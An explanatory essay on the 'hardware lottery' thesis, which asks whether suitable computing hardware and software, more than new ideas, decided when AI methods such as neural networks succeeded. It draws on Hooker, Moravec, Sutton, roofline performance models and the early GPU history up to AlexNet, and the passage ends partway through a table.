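# The hardware lottery and whether computing power sets the pace of AI ideas

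## What does it mean to say that hardware sets the pace of AI ideas?

By 1989 researchers had two of the main ideas behind modern image recognition. One was backpropagation, a procedure for training a neural network from its own errors. The other was the convolutional network, a design that is used to detect the same small patterns in every part of an image. Yet neural networks became the dominant method for image recognition only after 2012.

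One explanation is that the ideas needed machines that did not yet exist. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, introduced the term hardware lottery for cases where an idea wins "because it is suited to the available software and hardware", rather than because it is better than the alternatives. The losing ideas may be good ones that appeared when the available software and hardware did not suit them.

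People often pair this history with a stronger claim. If AI's main ideas were held back for decades by a lack of computing power, and computing power is now plentiful, then an idea still missing for artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can) might come into wide use very soon after its discovery.

The wait before 2012 lasted anywhere from 23 to nearly 50 years, depending on which step one counts from. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation to 1963, its reinventions to 1976 and 1988, and the convolutional design to 1982. Researchers combined the two in 1989.

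### What the computer has to do

A neural network is a large formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training means finding good values for them. The computer feeds an example through the formula, such as a photograph represented as a list of numbers, and compares the output with the right answer. Backpropagation then works backwards through the formula to find how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower the error. The computer shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, then repeats the process with more examples, often millions of times.

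The formula consists of layers. A layer takes in a list of n numbers, x, and puts out a list of m numbers, y:

y = f(Wx)

W is a matrix, a grid of weights with m rows and n columns, and f is a simple function applied to each result separately, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. To get one output, the computer multiplies each of the n inputs by its own weight and adds up the products. That takes about 2n operations, so all m outputs take about 2mn. With 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the matrix multiplication takes about two million operations and f takes only about a thousand, so almost all the work is matrix multiplication.

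The unit in that count is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers in the computer's format for decimals. Researchers measure compute, the total amount of calculation, in FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Hooker (2024) points out in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the count for a given network is the same on any hardware. How long the calculation takes depends on the hardware.

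Time varies because chips differ in how much they can do at once. The central processing unit (CPU) of an ordinary computer can follow almost any list of instructions, but it carries out only a few at a time. A graphics processing unit (GPU), built to draw images, performs many simple calculations simultaneously. In the layer above, no output depends on another, so a GPU can compute a great many of them in parallel.

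Some networks are harder to split across processors. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), a leading design for language before 2017, reads a text one step at a time. Its internal state after the 500th word depends on its state after the 499th, so a passage of 1,000 words takes 1,000 consecutive steps, however many processors are available. The transformer, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017, processes all positions of a sequence in parallel during training, and each position can draw directly on the ones before it. When it generates text, it still has to work one piece at a time. Today's large language models are mostly transformers. The hardware lottery idea raises the question of whether the design won because it learns language better or because GPUs could train it faster, which we cannot answer from the FLOP count alone.

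### Three ways to lose

Hooker's term covers at least three different misfortunes, and it matters a good deal which one is meant.

An idea can need more compute than anyone has. It runs on existing machines, but only at a size too small to do anything impressive. Waiting solves this, because each generation of chips brings the useful size closer. In the extreme case, no machine exists that can run the idea. Hooker gives the example of Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable mechanical computer in 1837 but never built it, partly because he could not get sufficiently precise parts. Engineers had to rediscover several of its principles about a century later.

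Compute may also be plentiful but of the wrong kind, which is the central point of Hooker's account of the years before 2012. A CPU fetches data from memory through a narrow channel, and the huge matrices of a neural network overload it. She compares a 2012 Google project, which used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats, with work published a year later that did the same task on two CPU cores and four GPUs. Waiting for more of the same chips is a poor remedy in this case, because somebody has to build a different chip or notice that one already exists for another purpose. Some machines were built specially for AI in the 1980s, including the Connection Machine, but Hooker says that their designers mostly had logic programming in mind and that neural networks gained little.

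A lack of suitable software can also hold an idea back. Until the mid-1990s, AI students learned Lisp and Prolog, two programming languages that handle logical expressions well. These languages suited symbolic AI, in which people write down knowledge as explicit rules, but made neural networks awkward to program. Hooker finds no clearly suitable language for neural networks before Matlab in 1992, and no well-developed set of tools before the 2000s. She also concludes that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted easily with the tools of the day.

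### The pacing claim as an argument

The pacing claim is that the arrival of enough suitable computing power, more than new insight, set the dates at which AI ideas succeeded. Extended to AGI, it becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. The key ideas of today's AI existed early, often decades before they succeeded.
2. They failed at first mainly for lack of suitable compute and data.
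3. Once compute and data arrived, researchers adopted the ideas quickly.
4. Compute is now abundant, and flexible enough for the next idea.
5. So researchers would quickly adopt an idea still missing for AGI, once someone found it.

The first three premises are about the past and need historical evidence. Premise 4 is about the present and links that history to a forecast. Someone could accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the next idea might need a machine that nobody has built.

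That is close to Hooker's position. She holds that most of the algorithmic parts of deep learning had been in place for decades (premise 1), and she argues that unsuitable hardware explains much of the delay (premise 2), though data plays hardly any part in her explanation. Her chronology also fits quick adoption (premise 3). Researchers began using GPUs for neural networks in the 2000s, and results on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, then jumped in 2011, 2012 and 2015.

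Hooker disagrees with premise 4. She worries that chips specialised for today's networks make it more expensive to try anything else, and she thinks the next breakthrough may need a different combination of hardware, software and algorithm. She draws no conclusion about AGI, but her reasoning suggests that a really new idea might look like a failure for years, as neural networks did.

Hooker relies on what she calls the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy families, which holds that success takes many things going right and that a single missing factor is enough for failure. On that principle, bad hardware can make an idea fail, but good hardware alone cannot make one succeed. The pacing claim further requires that hardware was usually the last factor to arrive. Hooker also concedes that evidence is hard to get, since it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded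 on different machines.

Which of the three misfortunes held back early neural networks affects what to expect for new ideas today. If the only problem was too little compute, today's abundant compute should help almost any successor. If the chips were the wrong kind, it helps only the ideas that suit the chips. If software was the obstacle, the delay for a new idea would depend on how long people take to write the tools for it.

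### Moravec and raw power

The belief that AI needed more powerful computers to progress is much older than the GPU boom. Hans Moravec, a roboticist who was then a student at Stanford, argued in his essay *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that the field's machines were about a million times too weak. He also argued that this shortage was distorting research by leading researchers to look for clever shortcuts that might not exist.

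Moravec reached this figure by comparing a computer with the eye and brain. A PDP-10, a standard machine in AI laboratories, took about 160 seconds to run one simple filter over an image of a million pixels. He estimated that the human visual system does the equivalent of 10,000 such passes every second, so the computer was 1.6 million times too slow. He then cut this to 100,000 because a program need not apply every filter to every part of every picture. He also made a separate estimate for the whole brain, based on the number of neurons and how often they can change state, and again got about a million. He compared the situation to early aviation, when designers with weak engines struggled over every detail of the wing: "With enough power anything will fly." He thought the gap could close in about ten years.

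His adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was not persuaded and wrote a page of comments on the essay the same month. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec*, McCarthy (1976) saw no guarantee that the ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He suspected that existing computers were powerful enough if someone programmed them well. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in 160,000 seconds, or just under two days. McCarthy argued that if a brute-force solution to vision existed, Moravec could have shown it working slowly, since he had already used several times that much computer time. McCarthy granted that the shortest path to AI might well include the million-fold increase in processing power.

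Moravec and McCarthy disagreed about whether hardware sets the pace of AI ideas. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled McCarthy's view that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, a shortage McCarthy jokingly put at "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins".

The ten-year forecast failed, and Moravec later gave a reason in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). Computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the typical AI program, he wrote, kept running at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS). Tighter budgets and a growing number of research groups had pushed the field onto ever cheaper machines. Chess was the exception, because computer companies wanted the publicity and lent chess programmers their best hardware. Chess programs improved steadily until IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov,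 in 1997.

After 1990 the computing power available to individual AI programs doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and Moravec saw old ideas starting to work in speech recognition, translation and self-driving vehicles. "Seeds long ago alleged barren are suddenly sprouting," he wrote. His observation is close to the historical half of the pacing claim. He also estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS, and that cheap machines would reach that speed in the 2020s.

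Moravec also argued that a general-purpose machine may use ten or more times the resources of one specialised for a task, but that when the task changes, as it usually does in research, programmers can reuse the general machine but must replace the specialised one.

### Sutton's bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), drew on much the same history in *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). He argued that general methods that make use of computation win in the end, by a large margin, because computing keeps getting cheaper. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress levels off and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes it. He named two kinds of method that seem to keep improving without limit as computation increases: search, which tries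 out many possibilities, and learning.

His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In chess, programs built on human understanding of the game lost to programs that relied on massive search. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, with programs that also learned by playing against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat the statistical methods.

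Some practitioners hold a strong version of this view. Samuel Albanie, who works on evaluating AI systems, calls it "the Compute Theory of Everything" and traces it to Moravec. In *Reflections on 2025*, he says he was converted in early 2021, when a simple system trained with far more compute outperformed the vision designs he had spent months on.

Sutton and Hooker both say that computers decided which ideas won, but they ask different questions about how. Sutton treats computation as a single quantity that keeps getting cheaper, and asks which methods can use more of it. Hooker asks which methods run well on the machines of the day. Suppose a learning method keeps improving with more calculation but needs many small, irregular steps that a GPU handles badly. Sutton's lesson favours it in the long run. Hooker's account suggests that a rival method built from matrix multiplications would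 benefit more from each new chip, and that researchers might drop the first method long before its advantage showed.

In 2024, Hooker agreed with only part of Sutton's essay. She wrote that scale had brought persuasive gains and is the safest bet for a company planning its next quarter, but that a network's design determines how much each extra unit of compute improves its performance. One of her examples is Aya 23 8B, a language model that easily outperformed the older BLOOM 176B despite having only 4.5% as many parameters (weights).

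Sutton's lesson is also narrower than the pacing claim. It is about which kind of method wins, not how soon someone finds it or how quickly others adopt it. His own account of speech recognition includes both the arrival of massive computation and the discovery of a means to use it.

### Hardware overhang

In the history so far, ideas have mostly come before the hardware they needed. A hardware overhang is the reverse, where existing hardware could support much better performance if researchers had better algorithms. Some writers call this an algorithmic overhang.

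AI Impacts, in *Hardware overhang*, defines the term more narrowly for forecasting, as a situation where enough hardware already exists to run many copies of powerful AI by the time someone develops the software for it. The first such system would then not stay rare for long. If the software came first, while suitable hardware was still expensive, powerful AI would start out costly and scarce. *Measuring hardware overhang*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that creating a neural network takes orders of magnitude more compute than running it, so the machines that trained the first system could run many copies of it.

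Premise 4 of the argument above is close to the claim that an overhang exists now. It adds the condition that existing hardware would suit the new algorithm, which these definitions leave implicit.

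## How can a chip make one idea look better than another?

We can partly calculate whether existing hardware would suit a new algorithm. A chip running a program has to do calculations and move numbers between its memory and its calculating circuits, and either job can hold up the other. Two programs with the same FLOP count can therefore take very different times, and a program with fewer FLOP can easily be slower than one with more.

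### Calculating and moving data

There is a simple model of this in NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, a manual from the leading maker of GPUs. Suppose a program performs W FLOP and moves Q bytes to or from memory, on a chip that can calculate at P FLOP per second and move B bytes per second. Calculating takes W/P seconds and moving the data takes Q/B seconds. The chip can do both at once, so the total is roughly the longer of the two times. Dividing the work W by that total gives the speed the program can reach:

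attainable speed = the smaller of P and B × (W/Q)

W/Q, the number of calculations for each byte moved, is the program's arithmetic intensity. Williams, Waterman and Patterson introduced the formula, known as the roofline model, in *Roofline* (2009). On a graph of speed against arithmetic intensity, the line slopes upwards while memory is the limit, then goes flat at the chip's peak speed, like a roof.

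The Rubin is a GPU that NVIDIA put into full production in 2026. NVIDIA lists its peak speed as 4,000 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 19.2 trillion bytes per second. Dividing the first figure by the second shows that a program has to do about 208 calculations for every byte it moves, or the chip will spend time waiting for data.

One job multiplies two matrices, each with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. A second job, for comparison, multiplies one such matrix by a vector, which is a list of 10,000 numbers. In both jobs, each number takes up two bytes.

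| | Matrix × matrix | Matrix × vector |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP | 2 trillion | 200 million |
| Bytes moved | 600 million | 200 million |
| Arithmetic intensity | about 3,300 | about 1 |
| Time to calculate | 500 microseconds | 0.05 microseconds |
| Time to move the data | 31 microseconds | 10.4 microseconds |
| Attainable share of peak speed | 100% | 0.5% |

The matrix-matrix product needs 10,000 times as many FLOP as the matrix-vector product but takes only 48 times as long. The chip uses each fetched number 10,000 times in the matrix-matrix product, but uses each weight only once in the matrix-vector product. These are best cases, since in the model a program never fetches the same number twice.

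This is why people train neural networks on batches, groups of examples that go through the network together. According to the NVIDIA guide, a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs has an arithmetic intensity of 315 when the batch has 512 examples and 1 when it has a single example. The threshold also varies between chips. It is about 295 on the H100, an older GPU, according to NVIDIA's figures. An operation with an intensity of 250 could therefore run a Rubin at full speed but would leave an H100 about 15% short of its peak.

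A program with high arithmetic intensity can still leave much of the chip idle if it has too few independent calculations to spread over it. The guide's example is a single chain of instructions that reads 16 bytes and then does 16,000 operations. Its intensity is 1,000 operations per byte, yet nearly all of the GPU sits idle.

The peak speed also applies only to matrix multiplication. Modern GPUs have special circuits for it, called tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers. Operations that do not fit into such blocks, such as the exponentials that transformers need, have to use slower circuits. *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (2026) describes how matrix speed grew so much faster than exponential speed that exponentials came to take up a substantial share of the time. NVIDIA then doubled the speed of the exponential circuits in its next version of the chip.

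### One step at a time or all at once

When an LSTM processes a single text, each step multiplies the weight matrices by one vector, which is the slow job in the table. Processing many texts at once turns these into matrix-matrix products, but the steps within each text must still run in order, and memory limits how many long texts fit.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the chain of steps. Their transformer uses attention, in which every position in a text produces three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The computer compares each query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. If the queries, keys and values are the rows of three matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

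Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of each key and softmax is the function that turns scores into weights. When the model must predict the next word, a mask hides the later positions. Almost everything here is matrix multiplication, for all positions at once.

Attention can need more calculations than an LSTM, especially on long texts. For a text of n positions with m numbers at each, Vaswani and colleagues report that the work per layer grows with n²m for attention and nm² for a recurrent layer (one that works step by step, as an LSTM does). With 1,000 positions and 512 numbers, and ignoring constant factors, that is about 512 million operations for attention and 262 million for the recurrent layer. At 10,000 positions attention needs about 20 times as many as the recurrent layer. But the number of steps that have to happen in order stays constant for attention,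 while it rises with n for the recurrent layer. A transformer's memory of the text also grows as the text gets longer, so in practice its designers have to set a maximum length, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size (*Fast weight programming and linear transformers*, 2025).

Vaswani and colleagues also let hardware guide a smaller choice, between two common kinds of attention. One scores a query and key with a small neural network, and the other multiplies them together. In theory they take similar amounts of calculation, but multiplying was much faster in practice because highly optimised matrix multiplication code already existed. Earlier work had found that multiplying gave worse results when the lists were long. The team chose it anyway and added the √d in the formula to address this.

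LSTMs do not have to be trained one step at a time. In *ParaRNN*, Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) trained them in parallel by treating a whole text as one large system of equations, each linking one state to the state before. Their program guesses all the states at once, replaces the equations with straight-line approximations around that guess, and solves those to get its next guess. Solving the approximate equations takes a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the text's length, so about 10 for 1,000 words. Repeating the whole process three times was enough in every case they tried, so about 30 rounds can replace 1,000 steps. Although the method does more calculation in total, it ran up to 665 times faster than the plain step-by-step version.

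The team at Apple had to simplify the LSTM to make this practical. Normally each unit of the state depends on all the units at the previous step, but in their version it depends only on its own past, and other layers mix the units afterwards. They also borrowed some components from newer designs. At about 7 billion parameters, their model had a perplexity of 9.16 (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). A transformer scored 9.55, and Mamba2, a recent recurrent design with steps simple enough to parallelise directly, scored 8.62. The transformer still beat the LSTM on some of the question-answering tests. In a separate test with single-layer networks, the LSTM was perfect at parity, here meaning telling odd counts from even ones, while the transformer got 53%, hardly better than guessing.

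Slow training was a good part of the LSTM's problem, and the LSTM was not the dead end it seemed a few years after 2017. However, the version that caught up was one Danieli and colleagues had reshaped to suit GPUs, which took new mathematics and new code but no new kind of chip.

### Zeros that save no time

Researchers can often set most of a trained network's weights to zero with little loss of accuracy. This is called unstructured sparsity if the zeros can fall anywhere in the weight matrix. Multiplying by a matrix with 90% zeros needs only a tenth of the FLOP, because the multiplications by zero add nothing to the result.

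On a GPU, the saving from skipping zeros tends to disappear. Tensor cores work on whole blocks, and the chip also fetches data in blocks, so it can skip a zero only if the entire block is zero. If 95% of the weights are zero, scattered at random, the chance that all 256 weights in a 16-by-16 block are zero is 0.95²⁵⁶, or about two in a million, so practically every block still needs processing.

The alternative is to store only the non-zero weights, each with a label giving its position, but the labels take up space. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning Under Resource Constraints for Hardware-Efficient Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when half the weights are zero, a standard format of this kind needs about 1.5 times as much memory as the full matrix. The calculation then has to run on the GPU's general-purpose circuits. These can handle scattered data, but *Weight-sparse transformers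 have interpretable circuits* (2025) notes that they are much slower than tensor cores. If they run at a twentieth of the speed, a program with a tenth of the FLOP takes twice as long as one that uses the full matrix on tensor cores.

Measurements from 2026 are consistent with this. *Heterogeneous Structured Pruning* tested a language model of 2.7 billion parameters on a small NVIDIA GPU. Even with most of the weights removed, the programs for the most finely scattered zeros ran slower than ordinary dense multiplication. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) calls the same pattern on large modern GPUs "a frustrating paradox", but presents new kernels (small programs that each perform one operation and are tuned to a particular chip) that get substantial speedups from unstructured sparsity.

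Chip designers have added support for one version of the idea, in which the zeros follow a regular pattern. Recent NVIDIA GPUs can skip zeros if at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which in theory can at most double the speed. *Compression Trinity* (2026) explains that this is hard to use in training because backpropagation multiplies by the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the groups of four no longer line up in the direction the chip needs.

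In 2020 Hooker cited unstructured pruning as a successful technique that the chips and software of the time could not exploit. She thought it was reasonable to expect the next few generations of chips or specialised kernels to fix this. Six years later, kernels are starting to fix it, but the hardware mostly supports pruning that follows a regular pattern.

### Comparisons in hours

Researchers usually have a fixed amount of time on a fixed set of chips. Suppose two teams each get 100 hours on the same type of GPU. One team's idea runs at 40% of the chip's peak speed and the other's runs at 2%, so the first team gets 20 times as many FLOP. Even if the second idea needs only a fifth of the FLOP to reach a given accuracy, it takes four times as long. After 100 hours it will probably be behind, and the team may well conclude that it does not work.

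Comparing the ideas by FLOP would reverse the ranking, provided that somebody had counted the FLOP. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that training their smaller transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about a seventh of the figure for Google's earlier LSTM-based translation system, which scored lower on English-to-German translation. They multiplied the training time by the number of GPUs and by an assumed speed for each GPU. If a recurrent model left its GPUs half idle, the estimate would count the idle time as calculation. The comparison is therefore one of GPU hours, and it does not show how much of the transformer's advantage came from learning more per calculation.

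FLOP counts also mislead in the other direction. A researcher who removes 90% of a model's weights can truthfully report a tenfold cut in calculation, even if the model runs no faster and a user who pays by the hour saves nothing.

NVIDIA, which sells the chips, now advises designers on the shape of their models. Its recommendations include making the dimensions multiples of at least 128, so that they fill the chip's blocks, and choosing wide models with fewer layers over deep ones, as far as accuracy allows. NVIDIA says that models that fit the hardware "scale better, cost less, and reach wider adoption", which is close to Hooker's thesis.

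### The machines that came too early

Hooker's historical cases show the same mechanism at the scale of whole machines rather than kernels. She says that engineers developed the technology Babbage lacked, vacuum tubes, for radio and radar, and that codebreakers in the Second World War then used it for computing. By then no continuous line of work led back to Babbage.

Neural network researchers knew early that they wanted massively parallel machines. Hooker cites *Parallel Models of Associative Memory*, a series of essays from the early 1980s that argued networks would need them. By her account, the parallel machines of that decade mostly served other purposes and did not last. Thinking Machines, the company behind the Connection Machine, went bankrupt after its initial funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, dried up. Chips designed for neural networks followed in the 1990s,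 including an analog chip in 1991 and HipNet-1 in 1998. Hooker calls these promising but short-lived. Every design change meant paying for new custom silicon, the projects shared no common software, and there was no consumer market to spread the cost.

Special chips also had to compete with ordinary processors that kept getting faster. Hooker puts the improvement at about a thousandfold between 1980 and 2010, or a doubling every three years. At that rate, a special chip twice as fast as a standard one would lose its lead in three years, and by her figures a modern chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop. A chip ten times as fast would have kept its lead for about ten years, long enough to be useful, but only to a customer who already believed in neural networks.

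The commercial side of this account fits the history of unusual computers in general. *Beyond Moore's Law* (Yazdanbakhsh, 2025), a history of hardware and software design by a Google DeepMind researcher, describes several unrelated to neural networks. Dataflow machines, which carry out each instruction as soon as its inputs are ready, never succeeded commercially. Yazdanbakhsh suggests that they were too complex, that conventional chips were gaining transistors quickly anyway, and that existing software assumed a conventional design. A later processor design called EPIC depended on compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions) that were not yet good enough. Its entirely new set of machine instructions also disrupted the software and tools built around existing PC processors.

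Yazdanbakhsh also describes two supercomputers, the CDC 8600 and the STAR, that failed because their designers relied too heavily on circuits for processing long lists of numbers and neglected ordinary one-at-a-time arithmetic, which real programs also needed. This history makes it plausible that good neural network chips could fail for lack of a market, but it does not show that the chips were good or that neural networks would have flourished on them in the 1990s.

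### Languages and portability

Software can bias a comparison in the same way as a chip. Hooker notes that Lisp and Prolog were awkward for neural networks, so most neural network researchers wrote in low-level languages such as C++ and had to build for themselves what symbolic programmers already had. Even if Lisp and Prolog helped keep symbolic AI popular, as she argues, its popularity must also have influenced which tools people built. McCarthy created Lisp for symbolic work, and a large community of neural network researchers would presumably have written better tools sooner, as they did once the field grew.

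Almost everyone now uses a few general frameworks, such as PyTorch, that appear to run on any device but depend on kernels tuned for each type of chip. Hooker complained in 2020 that different devices support different sets of operations and that kernels tuned for one chip can be very inefficient on another. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince, Hooker and colleagues found that the leading frameworks could lose more than 40% of their key functions when moved to a different type of hardware. Some of the functions that still worked became drastically slower.

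More recent work shows how much the kernel matters even on a single chip. Danieli and colleagues wrote several versions of their parallel LSTM, all with the same mathematics. One that used PyTorch for part of the work ran at about half the speed of Mamba on sequences of 512 steps, and one that ran entirely in a single custom kernel was about 1.5 times as fast as Mamba. A researcher who had only the PyTorch version would have reported that LSTMs are slow.

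*Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) reports a similar result for zeros in whole blocks, a pattern that ought to suit a GPU. In tests on layers whose sparse part had 5% non-zero weights, PyTorch's own beta code was slower than dense multiplication at every block size. Custom kernels were faster than dense multiplication, by 1.49 times for 16 by 16 blocks and 2.33 times for 64 by 64. Few people with a new idea can also write such kernels, so many ideas are probably tested only with the slow code.

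### Is fit part of an idea's merit?

One could object that the hardware lottery has no real losers. An algorithm's speed depends on the machine that runs it, so it makes little sense to call one algorithm superior without naming the machine. On this view, running well on affordable hardware is part of what makes an idea good, just as a bridge design is better if it uses steel that people can buy. Yazdanbakhsh and Jan Wassenberg describe this view, in which deep learning "won fair and square", on the blog Computer Architecture Today before arguing against it.

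The objection is stronger than it may look, because matrix multiplication's advantage is only partly an accident of GPU design. Multiplying two n by n matrices takes about 2n³ operations on 3n² numbers, so each number is reused more as n grows. That reuse helps on any machine where fetching a number takes more time or energy than multiplying it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* predicts that sparse models, with their scattered zeros, will be significantly less efficient than dense ones even on hardware other than GPUs, because sparse multiplication is complicated.

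An idea that works well on one machine may not work well on another that somebody could have built. *FastOmniTMAE* (Kadhim, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) offers a small test of this with a Tsetlin machine, a learning method that uses logical rules instead of matrices of weights. To learn about the word "space", for instance, it might look for texts that contain "vehicle" and "vacuum", adjusting a counter for each word to decide which ones belong in the rule. This takes hardly any multiplication. The team ran the same training job on several devices, which required four separate versions of the program.

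The job took 493 seconds on an H100 GPU, more than five times as long as the 87 seconds it took on a single thread of the ordinary CPU in the same server. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits the user can rewire. One on a small development board, wired for this method, finished the job in 120 seconds, seven times faster than one core of the board's own CPU and four times faster than the H100. Someone who knew only the GPU result would badly underestimate how fast the method can run.

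The experiment tested only one workload, using code by the method's own developers, and a better GPU program might close some of the gap. The fastest device was a desktop CPU, at 58 seconds. The Tsetlin machines' word representations scored about as well as those of Word2Vec, a simple neural method from 2013, so the experiment doesn't suggest that Tsetlin machines are a neglected rival to today's language models.

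Both sides are right about different decisions. A team choosing what to train next month should count speed on available chips as a large part of an idea's merit. That speed is weak evidence of merit for someone deciding whether to build a chip for the idea or abandon it permanently. A fair comparison would run each idea on the best machine that could be built for the same money, but nobody has built that machine for most of the losing ideas.

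## What did GPUs make possible by 2012, and what else had been missing?

People most often support the pacing claim by citing image recognition, usually with GPUs as the hardware. This case is a good test of premise 2, that early neural networks failed mainly for lack of suitable compute and data, and premise 3, that researchers adopted them quickly once both were available. Papers from those years report how much faster GPUs were, and several of the people involved have said what they thought was missing.

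### Neural networks on graphics cards

At first, programmers had to express a neural network as graphics operations to run it on a GPU. In *GPU implementation of neural networks*, Oh and Jung (2004) stored the weights and inputs of a small network as textures, the images that a game wraps around its objects. They then had the card draw a rectangle over the whole screen, and the colour of each pixel gave one number in the product of the two matrices. The network looked for text in 11-by-11 patches of an image. Once trained, it ran about 20 times faster on an ATI Radeon card than on a CPU, but the speed-up did not extend to training. By their timings, the card spent 88% of its time preparing the textures and only 6% multiplying.

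The first gains in training were smaller. In *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms*, Steinkraus, Buck and Simard (2005) made a two-layer network train and run slightly more than three times faster. They turned to GPUs because dedicated machine learning hardware "typically ends up in disaster", which fits Hooker's account of the special chips of the 1990s. They considered other learning methods, including decision trees and support vector machines (which separate categories by drawing the widest possible boundary between them), but rejected them because they needed too much memory access. GPUs therefore already suited neural networks better in 2005, when much of the field preferred those other methods.

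A year later, Chellapilla and colleagues rewrote the convolutional network's main operation as a matrix multiplication. *High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Document Processing* reports that this change, together with a well-tuned software library, made the network 2.4 to 3.0 times faster on an ordinary CPU. Their GPU version was 3.1 to 4.1 times faster than the original, which made it only about a third faster than the improved CPU version.

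GPUs became much easier to program in 2007, when NVIDIA released the first version of CUDA, which let people write GPU programs in a language similar to C. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which learn one layer at a time from unlabelled data. Their GPU was 12 to 72 times faster than a dual-core CPU, with the largest speedups on the largest networks. Training a network with 45 million weights on a million examples took 29 minutes instead of more than a day. The published networks they listed for comparison had only 1.6 to 3.8 million weights, which they attributed partly to slow training. With the GPU, they could train a network with 100 million weights in about a day, instead of the several weeks a CPU would have needed.

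Scherer and Behnke (2009) reported in *Accelerating Large-scale Convolutional Neural Networks with Parallel Graphics Multiprocessors* that GPUs sped up convolutional networks by a factor of about 100. They noted that the value of such networks on high-resolution images was still largely unexplored because training took weeks.

These figures do not give a single speed-up for GPUs. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2020) calls the move to GPUs the turning point, and puts the gain at 5 to 15 times initially and more than 35 times by 2012. But Raina and colleagues measured the gain of 5 to 15 times for sparse coding, a different method from deep belief networks, for which the same paper reported 72 times. A speed-up also depends on how good the CPU program was, as the 2006 result shows.

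### An old method sets a record

In 2010 many researchers believed that deep networks needed more than plain backpropagation, which seemed to work badly with many layers because the error signal tends to shrink as it passes back through each one. The popular remedy was pre-training, in which each layer first learns from the data on its own. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* whether networks without pre-training just needed more training time.

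They used MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. Their best network had five hidden layers (layers between the input and the output) and 12 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35%, compared with the previous record of 0.39%. Training took 114.5 hours on one GTX 280, a gaming card. A CPU, which ran the network about 40 times slower, would have taken roughly six months.

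Hardly anything in the method was new. Cireşan and colleagues used basic backpropagation, an S-shaped function in each unit, and random starting weights drawn from a fixed range. Before every pass through the data, their program slightly rotated, stretched and warped all the training digits, so the network rarely saw the same image twice. This technique had helped set a record in 2003. That same year, a network with a single hidden layer of 800 units had reached an error rate of 0.70%. The team concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software".

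This is the best evidence for premise 2 from these years, because the main changes were more layers, more units and more training. The plain network beat the old record by only four digits in 10,000, which could easily be luck, but it had at least matched much more complicated systems.

Even here, the GPU was only part of the explanation. The team's smallest network, with 1.3 million weights, reached 0.49% error after 23.4 hours on the GPU. The same training would have taken about 39 days on the CPU, so a patient researcher without a GPU could have achieved more than half of the improvement over 0.70%. Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published such an attempt, and part of their answer was that deep plain networks at first glance looked no better than shallow ones. Researchers were unlikely to tie up a computer for 39 days to train a network they expected to fail.

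Warping also works unusually well for digits, because a slightly bent 3 is still a 3. Warping cannot turn a photograph of one dog into a photograph of another, so recognising ordinary objects would take a great many real photographs.

### What went into AlexNet

AlexNet was the neural network that convinced the field. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered it in the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its top five guesses included the correct category 85% of the time, ten percentage points better than the previous year's winner, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

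The team trained AlexNet on 1.2 million labelled images, using two GTX 580 gaming cards for five to six days. If each card was again about 40 times faster than a CPU, a single CPU would have needed well over a year for one run, and people design such networks by trial and error, which takes many runs. AlexNet had 60 million weights, a thousand times as many as a well-known network of similar design that Yann LeCun described in 1998. The memory on the cards and the time the team was willing to wait were the main limits on its size.

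But AlexNet was more than an old network on a new chip.

| Ingredient | What it does | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network with backpropagation | Provides the basic design and the training procedure | 1989 |
| Data augmentation | Makes extra training examples by shifting, mirroring and recolouring the images | In use by the 1990s |
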